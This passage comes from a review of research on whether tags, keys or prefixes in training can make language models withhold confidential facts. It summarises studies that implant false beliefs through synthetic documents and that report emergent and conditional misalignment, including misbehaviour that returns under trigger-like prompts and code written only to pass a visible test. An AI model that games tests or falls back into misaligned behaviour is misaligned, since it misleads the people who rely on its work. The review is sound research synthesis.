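With the key, the models answered almost as well as if nothing had been protected. Liu and colleagues list the result without the key only as "Refusal", but the counts in the last column follow from the accuracy, precision and recall they report. Some of the answers counted there may have been wrong, so the true leak rates could be lower. The models also refused 2% to 5% of the questions they should have answered. The test apparently reused the protected questions from training, so it doesn't show whether a model would refuse if asked about the same facts in another way.

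Protecting a whole subject worked better. When the researchers required the key for all medical questions, the models answered fewer than 1% of new ones without it.

The models also refused every protected question when the researchers tried random wrong keys of 5, 10 and 20 tokens. Blind guessing therefore seems unlikely to work, but the researchers didn't test keys that shared most of their tokens with the real one.

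If the real key leaks, anyone who can put it in the system prompt can ask for every protected fact. All authorized users share one fixed key, so the developer can't revoke it for one person, and replacing it would require more training. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping the key on its server and having software add it to the prompt after a user logs in. Other designs, such as *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026), put the private knowledge in a separate module that the key opens.

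A single key divides users into only two groups. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models to handle several permissions. Before answering, the model writes which permission the question needs, which one the user has and whether they match. In one test, the permissions covered hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity stored in the models' weights. When users had a permission for the wrong subject, the models let through at most 0.14% of their requests.

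The researchers trained the same models with SudoLM's method for comparison. The resulting models let through 79% to 100% of requests from users with the wrong permission, but only 4% to 18% from users with none. SudoLM was built for one key, so this is a hard test for it. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to detect a credential without learning to check whether it is the right one.

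In the chain method, the decision the model wrote in its reasoning controlled its answer. When the researchers inserted a false mismatch into that reasoning, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%. But the model could tell which permission it needed from the subject of the question, which it couldn't do with a question like who answers 555-0142.

### Access labels in pretraining

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) have come closest to building access rights in from the start. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, they pretrained small models to work in two arrangements, the ordinary one and one produced by a key, which is a list of swaps among about 5% of the weights. They then fine-tuned the rearranged version on private data while training the ordinary version to keep its original behavior. A model with 180 million weights recalled all 400 invented facts with the key and none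 without it. The key was part of pretraining, but the pretraining text was public and had no access labels, and the private facts entered the weights only in fine-tuning.

Earlier experiments did use warning tokens and "good" and "bad" tags in pretraining, but these described a text's content rather than who could read it. Suitable data is also scarce. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) notes that commonly used datasets rarely record users or security labels. The paper therefore had to derive access rights from other information, for example by giving each author of a journal article access to it.

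The lack of such experiments matters because fine-tuning on access rights requires someone to know what needs protection. To write a training pair about Okafor's line, Norland would have to know that the model had learned it. Labeling the stolen staff list during pretraining could in principle cover every line, including ones nobody thought to ask about. No one has tested whether a model would apply that label when an unauthorized user asked about a single line.

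## When does training make a model use a tag, and when does it ignore it?

Training encourages a model to use a tag only if the tag helps it predict something it couldn't predict from the surrounding words alone. Ignoring a tag barely affects the model's predictions if the tag repeats what the text makes obvious or makes no difference to the text. Confidentiality tags are prone to both problems. The most detailed evidence comes from experiments with artificial languages and with statements of varying reliability. These experiments didn't test whether a model keeps information confidential, but they suggest what kind of training a confidentiality tag would need.

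### How much can a tag help?

Let C be the context that the model has already seen, F the tag and Y the text that comes next. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(Y|C) is the average uncertainty about the next text for an ideal predictor that knows the context but not the tag. H(Y|C,F) is the uncertainty that remains if it knows the tag as well. The difference between them is the conditional mutual information:

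I(Y;F|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,F)

A language model's loss is its average surprise at the next text, so H(Y|C) is the lowest loss any model can reach without the tag, and H(Y|C,F) is the lowest it can reach with the tag. The difference, I(Y;F|C), is the most an ideal model can lower its loss by reading the tag. Castillo and colleagues prove that a model can get its loss below H(Y|C) only by using the tag.

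Suppose that two sources, A and B, are equally common. At some point in a document, a certain word has a probability of 0.9 if the document is from A and 0.1 if it is from B. With no context and no tag, the probability is 0.5, and the uncertainty about whether the word will appear is 1 bit. With the tag, the probability is either 0.9 or 0.1, and in both cases the uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

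The tag therefore reduces the uncertainty by about 0.53 bits. Now suppose earlier text has already made it 99% certain that the source is A. Without the tag, the probability of the word is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892, so the uncertainty is 0.494 bits. The tag then reduces it by only about 0.025 bits, a twentieth of the earlier reduction.

| Certainty about the source from context | Bits without tag | Bits with tag | Saving |
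|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 90% | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.211 |
| 99% | 0.494 | 0.469 | 0.025 |

A tag helps a model most in the first few words of a document, because the text itself can quickly reveal its source. For example, if sources A and B are equally common, two independent words that are each nine times more likely in A than in B give odds of 81 to 1 that the document came from A, a probability of almost 99%.

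On average, a tag can't lower the total training loss on a document by more than the uncertainty about the tag. If half of all documents are confidential, a two-valued tag can lower the loss by at most 1 bit per document, however long the documents are. If 1 in 1,000 is confidential, the average reduction is at most about 0.011 bits per document, although it can reach 10 bits on a confidential document. A web address can lower the loss much more, because there are many possible addresses and the path often contains words from the page. This fits the experiments of Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, in which addresses lowered the training loss noticeably but quality scores and topic labels did not.

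This limit applies to the loss, and it predicts other effects of a tag less well. In experiments by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, two-digit quality scores helped, although they have only 26 possible values and can save at most 4.7 bits per document. The fixed topic and format labels can save up to 9.2 bits but didn't help. They saw no clear relation between training loss and benchmark scores in general, and labels that hardly lowered the loss could still steer a model's output. A small saving therefore doesn't prove that a model has ignored a tag, even though it makes the tag easy to ignore.

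A confidentiality tag may do little to improve a model's predictions, for either of two reasons. First, the text may make the tag redundant. If Norland's staff list begins with "internal staff directory", the model can recognize the kind of document within a few words, and the tag adds almost nothing. Second, the tag may be unrelated to the wording. If some companies publish their staff lists, others keep them secret, and the lists look the same, then I(Y;F|C) is zero. Training a model only to predict these lists doesn't reward it for attending to the tag, even though only the tag distinguishes the public lists from the secret ones.

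### How can researchers tell whether a model uses a tag?

The amount of attention a model gives a tag can be a misleading measure of whether it uses the tag. When Fan, Hashemi and colleagues examined 100 documents with their web addresses, a large share of the attention went to the opening "https://", which carries no information about the document. Much less went to the domain and path, the parts that improve benchmark scores. Models often attend heavily to whatever tokens regularly come first.

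Comparing predictions under correct and incorrect tags is more informative. In the *KoCo* experiment described earlier, predictions were about 0.04 bits per token better with correct tags than with random ones. This shows that the model used the tag, but the difference may overstate how much the tag helped, since a wrong tag can make predictions worse than no tag.

Predicting text better with a tag is also different from handling text well without one. Higuchi and colleagues measured both with their 32 artificial grammars. Each sequence started as a single symbol, and in each of five steps the software replaced every symbol with two or three others, following one of two sets of rules. All the grammars were equally common, so knowing which one produced a sequence removes 5 bits of uncertainty.

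The training tags gave one, three or all five of the choices of rules, and a comparison model was trained only on blank tags. The models trained with tags had a much lower loss on test sequences with tags than on sequences without them, so they had learned to use the tags, as expected from the information argument. On test sequences with blank tags, every model had nearly the same loss. At the token in position 50, for example, the losses ranged from 0.7479 to 0.7484.

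The models differed greatly in what they could do without a tag, but the average loss did not show this. The table shows how often each model completed a sequence grammatically, by the length of the opening it received.

| Choices stated in training tags | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
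| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

On five-token prompts, models trained with detailed tags performed very poorly. On 25-token prompts, the models trained on partial tags did about 6 percentage points better than the one trained without tags. The most detailed tags gave no clear advantage at any length, so the benefit on longer prompts came from tags that left part of the grammar for the model to work out.

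Higuchi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the trade-off described earlier, in which tags help a model continue a text from a known source but give it less practice at working out the source. These effects roughly cancel in the average loss. The researchers recommend against tags that state much more than a typical prompt would reveal.

That advice is awkward for confidentiality, because a caller's short question contains no clue to where the answer came from. The results for tags that specified only one choice are more encouraging. Those tags did almost no harm on short prompts, and a confidentiality tag might also have just two values. But Higuchi and colleagues' models could infer the grammar from the pattern of the symbols, whereas a model deciding whether to name Okafor must recall whether that fact is confidential.

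### Learning which tags to believe

A tag can also matter because of how it relates to other documents. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested this by fine-tuning the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on facts about 4,000 famous people. Each person had a random string as an alias. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag. Separate training texts contained questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did ("Queen").

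In the first stage of training, one tag marked reliable definitions and another marked unreliable ones. If a reliable definition said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers to questions about xyz were true of Cleopatra, but if the definition was unreliable, they were true of somebody else. The tags were random strings, so they had no meaning from pretraining, unlike a plain-language disclaimer on a false document. The model could learn which tag marked reliable definitions only by connecting definitions with questions in other texts.

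The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases for new people, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it was true of the person in the definition. The model did better on aliases defined with the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs with different tags, aliases and groupings of people. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model got fewer answers right overall, but the gap between the tags was larger.

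We wouldn't expect this result from the information argument alone. Within a single definition, the tag doesn't help the model predict the alias or the name, because the researchers assigned both at random. The training losses on definitions with the two tags were almost identical. The tags mattered in the first stage because they indicated which definitions would help with questions elsewhere. The second stage had no questions, so nothing rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, but it still did. I(Y;F|C) limits how much a tag can improve the prediction of a text, but a model can continue to use a tag as it learned to in earlier training, even in texts where the tag doesn't improve prediction.

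Several conditions affected the result:

- **Reliability of the tag.** The researchers varied how often the reliable tag marked a true definition and the unreliable tag a false one. At 50%, the tags meant nothing and the model didn't distinguish between them. The gap grew as the tags became more accurate. At 95%, the model took up false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though it had also trained on questions whose answers contradicted the false ones.
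- **Model size.** In the Pythia family, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger models. Part of the reason may be that larger models know more about the people, and a model has to know that Socrates didn't live in the UK to notice that a definition is false. The researchers also found the effect in Llama 2 with 7 billion weights.
- **Word order.** The name had to come last. If it came before the alias, the model could hardly answer direct questions about the alias, much as in the experiments on the reversal curse. If the order was alias, name, tag, the effect disappeared for direct questions and became weaker for the others.
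- **Batch size.** Larger batches, in which each update averages over more examples, made the effect weaker. With nearly the whole dataset in one batch it disappeared, but the model also did worse on every kind of question.

Given the finding on reliability, a model can learn from labels that software assigns to web pages even if some are wrong. But if the labels are usually right, the model may follow the wrong ones too.

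In the second stage, the researchers also gave some definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the names behind the aliases, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. We would expect the opposite if it had simply learned to trust the reliable tag. It may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable tag, but that wouldn't explain why it did better with the new tag than with the reliable one. When the researchers combined both stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. They say they are unsure how to explain this. A model trained on "public" and "confidential" tags might therefore treat an unfamiliar label, such as "restricted", in a way that nobody intended.

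### Does the model remember the tag when it answers?

The model in this experiment probably did not retrieve the tag when it answered a question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's activations on questions about the aliases. When the definitions followed the standard order of tag, alias and name, the classifier could not predict which tag had come with an alias, or even whether the alias had a definition.

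The researchers suggest that the tag instead changed how the model learned. Each training example pushes the model's weights in some direction, described by its gradient. After the first stage, the researchers computed gradients for definitions the model had not yet trained on. When a definition had the reliable tag, its gradient was more similar in direction to that of the matching questions, so training on it would also do more to improve the answers. The researchers don't know what caused this alignment. The effect was weaker with large batches, which fits an explanation based on how small-batch training works, but performance also dropped in general, so this evidence is hard to interpret.

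For confidentiality, it matters whether a model remembers a document's label or only learns less from the document. A model that only learned less from Norland's staff list might be less able to name Okafor. But if it learned the line anyway, it would have no record that the line was confidential and no basis for refusing to share it. Reliability is also a poor proxy for confidentiality. The unreliable tag marked statements that contradicted the rest of the training data, whereas the staff list is accurate and other documents may well confirm it.

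When the alias came first, then the tag, then the name, the classifier could identify the tag from a question about the alias, and the model still learned more from reliable definitions. This is probably because the order trains the model to predict the tag after the alias, which it has to do again when a question mentions the alias. A developer who wants a confidentiality tag to be available when someone asks about 555-0142 might therefore put it after the number and before Okafor's name. A tag at the top of the staff list wouldn't train the model to predict the tag from the number. Nobody has tried this with confidential facts, and being able to recall the tag wouldn't by itself make the model refuse.

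These were toy datasets, and the researchers leave testing on the data companies use for training to future work. They showed that the effect doesn't depend on pretraining. It also appeared, though weakly, in a much smaller model that started from random weights and learned about sets of numbers.

### When the label's meaning is plain

A developer could use a tag with an ordinary meaning, such as "confidential", instead of a random string. In one variant, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used "is" and "is not" as the tags and skipped the first stage, so the model had no training on the tags' reliability. The model still learned more from the "is" statements than from the "is not" statements when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, but not when they asked about facts that followed from the statement, such as the person's country.

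Models can also misapply a label that is in their prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, multiple-choice questions with four options, along with a prediction of the answer and a statement of how often the predictor was right. A predictor with 25% accuracy is no better than chance, so the models should ignore its prediction. A predictor with 0% accuracy is always wrong, so they should rule out the option it names. In both cases, the models shifted substantially toward the predicted answer. They even shifted more when the stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%. This experiment tested statements in prompts, not tags in training data, but it shows that clearly stating a source's reliability is not enough to make a model respond to it correctly.

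*The SMeL Test*, which measures how well models distinguish between more and less trustworthy sources, found that larger models, more reasoning and better post-training helped in some combinations, but every model it tested was "far from perfect". One difficulty it points to is that training seldom shows a model several documents at once, and even more rarely several on the same subject. The model then has few chances to compare what different sources say.

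### Making the right response depend on the tag

Training for a specific response can fail too if something other than the tag predicts that response. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to follow instructions from a system's operator and only process text supplied by a user, with special markers showing which was which. But certain kinds of task always appeared in the operator's part of the training examples, so the models could do well by recognizing those tasks. When they swapped the contents of the two parts and left the markers in place, the models' responses hardly changed.

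They then added training examples with the contents swapped, so that the same task called for different responses depending on the marker. This made the model much better at keeping the two roles apart. Before the swap, the contents revealed the correct response, so I(Y;F|C) was close to zero. With the swapped examples, the model needed the marker to determine which response was right.

A confidentiality tag could work in the same way if Y is the response to a question and not the text of a document. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer questions about public phone numbers and refuse questions about confidential ones. The tag's value to the model then depends on how well the kind of information predicts the response:

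| Phone numbers that are confidential | Bits of uncertainty about whether to refuse, without the tag | Saving from a perfect tag |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

If every phone number in training is confidential, the model can learn to refuse all questions about phone numbers and never look at the tag. The tag is most useful if half of the numbers are public and nothing else distinguishes them from the confidential ones. If 5% of the responses in this balanced set contradict the tag, the information it provides about whether to refuse falls from 1 bit to 0.71 bits per response. That is still much more than it provides when 95% of the numbers are confidential.

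Real documents won't be balanced like this, because confidential lists tend to look different from public ones. A developer could invent several thousand companies, write similar staff lists and contact pages for them, and decide by coin toss which facts are confidential. The same sentence about who answers a phone would then be public for one company and confidential for another.

The questions also have to come without tags, since a caller won't supply one. If the prompt contains the tag, the model only has to read it, and a correct response would not show that it can remember which facts are confidential. The developer would need to keep the tagged documents separate from the questions, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did with their definitions. The model could then respond correctly to a new question only by connecting the fact with a tag it saw in another text.

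A model can still memorize the right response to each training question without using the tags. To check for this, the developer would have to leave some of the invented companies out of the question training. The model would see their tagged documents but no examples of answers or refusals about them. If it later answered questions about their public facts and refused those about their confidential facts, it would have learned a rule that depends on the tag. If it treated both kinds of fact alike, the tag would have had no effect on disclosure, however well the model did on the training questions.

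Random assignment protects against differences in content, but not against differences that the developer introduces when formatting the data. After Wang and colleagues dealt with the first shortcut, they found that their model was using another, which was to treat the text nearest the beginning of the prompt as the operator's instructions. It made many more mistakes when a few harmless sentences came before the real instruction. Adding examples with such sentences reduced the problem, but the researchers expect models to keep learning new shortcuts. For a confidentiality tag, a developer would have to vary document length, the position of each fact and how often it appears, because a model could learn to refuse based on any of these that happened to differ between public and confidential facts.

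## Does labeling a document change what the model learns from it?

Labeling a document usually doesn't stop a model from learning its content, but it can make the model less likely to bring that content up. The closest evidence comes from experiments that fine-tuned models on invented facts. Warnings that the documents were false did little to stop the models from believing plausible claims. Adding a meaningless prefix to the documents left the models' beliefs largely intact but made them mention the facts less often in unrelated conversations. The models still gave the facts when asked directly, so such a prefix would not keep information secret. However, the facts were not confidential, and the researchers did not train the models to withhold them.

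### Learning, believing and mentioning

A model that trains on Norland's staff list may memorize the line about Okafor. Researchers say the model also believes the fact if it relies on it in other tasks, for example by putting Okafor on the night shift when asked to draft a schedule. Mentioning the fact means revealing it in an answer. A model can know a popular myth without believing it, and it can believe something it never has occasion to mention.

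Confidentiality concerns what the model mentions, since Norland has no reason to want the model to doubt an accurate staff list.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply models believe facts that researchers implant. The researchers invented 24 false facts, from the plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. The documents averaged about 500 tokens each, for a total of about 20 million tokens per fact. The researchers mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a chat model with 70 billion weights, on one fact at a time, using the same next-token loss as pretraining.

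The models then applied the facts in tasks that didn't mention them. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might be asked to write software for a smart oven. The models also kept believing most of the facts when the researchers told them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and when a second model argued against the fact for four turns.

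Models treated absurd facts as true less consistently. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that asserted it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that implanted beliefs may be role-play or depend on context, so researchers need to check each one.

### Warnings that a document is false

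Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with a sentence at the top of every synthetic document, stating that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make a model believe something false. A longer version also summarized the claims and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both warnings weakened the models' belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the warning and recognized that the documents were false. A more conspicuous warning, which called each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", worked no better.

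The training loss probably explains this. As with a document tagged "confidential", training rewards the model for predicting the text after the label, even if that text falsely gives 450°F as the right temperature. Every synthetic document had the warning, so the model could reduce the loss equally well by making the claim likely everywhere or only after a warning.

The apparent credibility of the sources also made little difference. The models believed the facts about equally whether the researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but this altered the documents more than changing the sources did, so the cause is unclear. The names in Slocum and colleagues' documents had only the reputation they had gained in pretraining, whereas in the experiments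 on learned trust in tagged sources, an earlier stage of training had taught the model which tag to rely on.

One kind of label did prevent belief. The researchers replaced the documents with conversations between a user and an assistant, and began each one with a system prompt that described the false claims, stated that they were false and told the model to pretend they were true. When tested without the prompt, the model did not believe any of the claims. Both the conversation format and the instruction to pretend mattered. A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents prevented belief only in the absurd claims, and conversations with only a warning of falsehood weakened belief only in those claims.

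Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary beliefs. The system prompt may also have helped by supplying the claims, because a model that can read an answer in its prompt can give it without storing it in its weights. This can't be the whole explanation, since the longer warning also summarized the claims and the model still believed the plausible ones. But the paper describes no conversations that supplied the claims without the instruction to pretend, so we can't separate the two effects.

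A label may therefore need to tell the model how to respond, in a format where the model already tends to follow instructions. Even if such a label works, the tests measured only whether the model believed the claims, so someone might still be able to extract them from the weights.

### A prefix that keeps a fact out of unrelated conversations

Training on thousands of documents about one subject made the models bring it up too often. One implanted fact concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy, a model trained on this fact might add that treatments like Relyvrio require careful policy decisions.

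Slocum and colleagues used two methods to make the fine-tuned model mention the subject of the synthetic documents less often. They mixed ordinary web pages into the training data, and they put the same short, meaningless prefix, masked in the loss, in front of every synthetic document but not the web pages. The web pages reduced mentions of the subject, and adding the prefix reduced them further, especially in response to distantly related questions. The model still raised the subject somewhat more often than it had before fine-tuning. The two methods hardly changed its belief in the implanted fact.

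The result depended on the details of the method. When the model was trained with the prefix but no web pages, it mentioned the subject more often, probably because it had no examples of what to write without the prefix. Including the prefix in the loss weakened belief on some tests. The researchers also tried masking the first third of each document, or a summary placed before it, but some of these alternatives weakened belief too.

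Slocum and colleagues attribute the result to what the model learns to expect. Many of the synthetic documents introduce the false fact early, so a model with no other clue lowers its loss by expecting the fact's subject to come up in any text. If the documents always start with a prefix, the model can tie that expectation to the prefix. Users don't type the prefix, so the expectation affects the model's answers less.

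We can express this as a product. For a conversation c,

p(mention | c) = p(topic | c) × p(fact | topic, c)

The probability that a model mentions a fact is the probability that the topic comes up multiplied by the probability that the model then states the fact. Suppose training with the prefix reduces how often the topic comes up in unrelated conversations from 10% to 1%, and the model states the fact 90% of the times it does. The model then mentions the fact in 0.9% of those conversations instead of 9%. But when a user asks about the fact directly, the topic has already come up, so the model states the fact 90% of the time whether or not it was trained with the prefix.

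In the belief tests, models trained with the masked prefix in the main experiments still stated most implanted facts when asked directly without the prefix. The prefix affected whether a model volunteered a fact, but the model usually still gave it when asked. Slocum and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they describe the method as teaching a model to mention the fact only when the prefix is present.

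This is the closest evidence that a tag can control what a model mentions while the knowledge remains in its weights. The prefix was meaningless and appeared only in training, yet it reduced mentions without a matching loss of belief. If Norland's staff list had such a tag, the model might be less likely to name Okafor when asked for tips on shipping furniture. It would probably still name Okafor when asked who answers 555-0142 at night.

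Less direct questions can also lead a model to reveal the fact. The prefix left the models almost unable to identify an implanted fact when the researchers told them that they had recently been trained on false information. But models often revealed the fact when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, because the synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. A general question written in the style of internal company documents might similarly lead a model to reveal the content of the staff list.

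The models may also keep no usable record that a fact came from a labeled document. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model, Slocum and colleagues trained classifiers on the model's internal activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. The classifiers failed to flag the most plausible implanted facts as false. Some still went undetected after the researchers changed the classifiers' training data so that any trace of the synthetic documents would have helped detect them. This evidence is only indirect because the classifiers were trained to detect falsehood, not the prefix.

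### Inoculation prompting

Fine-tuning can also tie a habit to an instruction, so that the habit mostly disappears when the instruction does. In inoculation prompting, a developer adds an instruction asking for an unwanted trait to the training examples, then removes it when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When each example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals.

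In another version of the experiment, closer to tagging part of a corpus, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish ones had the instruction. When no answers had the instruction, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time after training and in French about 40%. When the Spanish half had it, the model reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues think that the instruction works by making the trait unsurprising. If the instruction already makes Spanish likely, the model can fit the training data with less change to its default behavior. This explanation requires the instruction's meaning to affect the model, and their results support that. Models fine-tuned on insecure code can start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, a problem called emergent misalignment. Instructions that described the bad behavior prevented most of this,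 but a meaningless string did not.

A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tested the method on four problems, including code written only to pass a visible test and agreement with users' wrong answers. Instructions that produced more of the bad behavior before fine-tuning tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Small changes in wording could make a large difference. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

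Although meaning matters, a meaningless prefix still reduced mentions of Relyvrio. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) offers a possible explanation from seven experimental setups. Any fixed string that accompanies a trait in training can become a cue for it, so the model shows the trait less when the string is missing. Rephrasing the instruction from one example to the next reduced this effect. The effect can also suppress traits that the developer wants to keep. A tag on every document from Norland might make the model less likely to mention the company's public facts when the tag is absent.

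A bigger problem for confidentiality is that the suppressed trait is still in the model. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts similar in form to the training instruction brought misaligned behavior back, even when the prompts were harmless or meant the opposite. Misalignment was less common when the model had trained on its own outputs or on examples with written reasoning, but it did not disappear. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that prompts were more likely to bring the behavior back if they produced internal activations similar to those from the training instruction. Similar wording only partly predicted this effect, so filtering prompts for particular words may not help much.

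A direct question about a secret may be such a prompt, since it has the same subject as the document that contained the secret. Wichers and colleagues also found that two of the six models they tested became more likely to follow requests for the unwanted behavior after inoculation.

Suppressing one answer doesn't guarantee that the model will give a good one instead, either. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely learned to correct a user's false claim. A developer who wants a model to refuse a request for a confidential phone number, rather than invent a number, would probably have to train for that separately.

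### Would tags in pretraining have the same effects?

The experiments described so far fine-tuned models that had already finished pretraining. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) did part of the training earlier, in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a base model with 120 billion weights and taught the model its meaning using 300 million tokens of synthetic documents. In these documents, AI systems behaved harmfully in a "quarantine" context marked by the token and normally elsewhere. The researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text.

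After teaching the model to hold conversations, they fine-tuned it on 18,447 examples of risky advice about money, health and extreme sports, with the new token in the system prompt. They then tested it without the token. It gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but no such midtraining. On broader tests of misaligned behavior, the rates were 17% and 41%. Harmless habits in the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German, still carried over, so the model had still learned from the examples.

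These results suggest that a label can acquire a meaning in one stage of training and affect what the model learns in a later one. But ordinary inoculation prompting was better at preventing risky advice and needed no midtraining. Part of the benefit also did not depend on the label's meaning, since misalignment still fell, though by less, when the documents described a quarantine context in which the AI related every question to baking or another harmless subject.

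The boundary was also easy to cross by accident. The table shows results for system prompts that contained an ordinary word related to quarantine but not the token itself.

| System prompt in the test | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

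Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the rates were 0% and 2% with all four prompts, so the fine-tuning had connected the behavior to related words as well as to the token. A new token for confidential documents might have the same weakness, with words such as "internal" or "private" also leading the model to reveal the content.

More midtraining did not reliably help. Training on 10 million tokens of synthetic documents had little effect. The best result came with 300 million tokens, after which the model gave risky advice 26% of the time, but the rate rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. The method was ineffective with a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results with a 550-billion-parameter one. O'Brien and colleagues had tuned it for the 120-billion-parameter model and can't fully explain these differences.

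Of these results, the failure of warnings seems most likely to carry over to pretraining. Slocum and colleagues used the pretraining loss on ordinary-looking documents, and belief in implanted facts stayed level or grew stronger as model size increased from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. But their chat model had already learned what a false document was. At the start of pretraining, a model hasn't learned what any label means, so it would be trained on many documents marked "confidential" before it learned the meaning of that word.

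A developer could teach the label's meaning first. Tan and colleagues tried this with a small chat model, training it to use capitals when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then used those sentences as inoculation prompts. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a plain instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" was weaker than a plain instruction to use capitals. Teaching a label's meaning through training can therefore help, though not consistently.

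The masked-prefix result is less likely to matter in pretraining. The prefix reduced the model's tendency to bring up a subject unprompted, which comes from training on that subject at length. Slocum and colleagues could detect the implanted fact in a model's activations even when it was processing unrelated web pages. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also examined models trained on synthetic documents, and found that methods for reducing such traces also affected belief in the facts. In pretraining, Norland's staff list would be a tiny part of a varied corpus, so the model would have little tendency to bring up Okafor. The main risk would be a direct question, where the prefix did not help.

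Models also typically came to believe an implanted fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, whereas a leaked line might appear only a few times. The model might learn such a line less firmly, so a label might have more influence, but these experiments don't test that.

Mixing labeled documents with a lot of other text could make the results look better than they are. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt also asked it to format its answer like code. A developer who tested a tagged model only with everyday questions could similarly miss a leak, so the test would also need prompts that resemble the confidential documents, such as a half-finished staff list with Okafor's line left blank.

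## Can web-scale data be labeled for source and sensitivity?

Developers can easily tag most web text with its web address because the crawler records it, but they have no reliable way to label text by who may know its contents. That depends on relationships and agreements that are often not stated in the text. Software can find many of the phone numbers in a corpus, and recent classifiers do such work cheaply. But the line "M. Okafor, night dispatch, 555-0142" reads the same whether Norland published it or it leaked. The studies in this section mostly measured the quality and cost of labels, and none tested whether a model withholds information labeled confidential.

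### How much does a web address cover?

A developer who keeps the addresses from a crawl can give every page a source tag, but some tags cover far more text than others. In DCLM, the public web corpus that Gao and colleagues used for their main experiments, the most frequent 0.2% of domains supply 41.6% of the documents, and the most frequent 2% supply 65.1%. The other 98% supply the remaining third, with roughly 100 documents or fewer each.

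A small team could record what each of the largest sites publishes and on what terms, but it could not do this for the long tail of small companies and obscure forums. A model is also unlikely to learn what a tag means from a few dozen documents.

Even a correct address identifies a page's host, not its author. On a site where anyone can post, official pages and strangers' uploads share the same domain. The tag "leakforum.example" identifies the forum that hosts Norland's staff list but doesn't show that the list came from Norland. If a blogger quotes the line about Okafor, the quotation gets the blog's tag.

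Copies are common even in collections that researchers have used for years. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited 400,000 scanned pages from the records of lawsuits against tobacco companies. About 35% of the pages in the test set had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. When a developer removes duplicates from a web corpus, the remaining copy may not have the original address.

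### What happens to labels when people pass data on?

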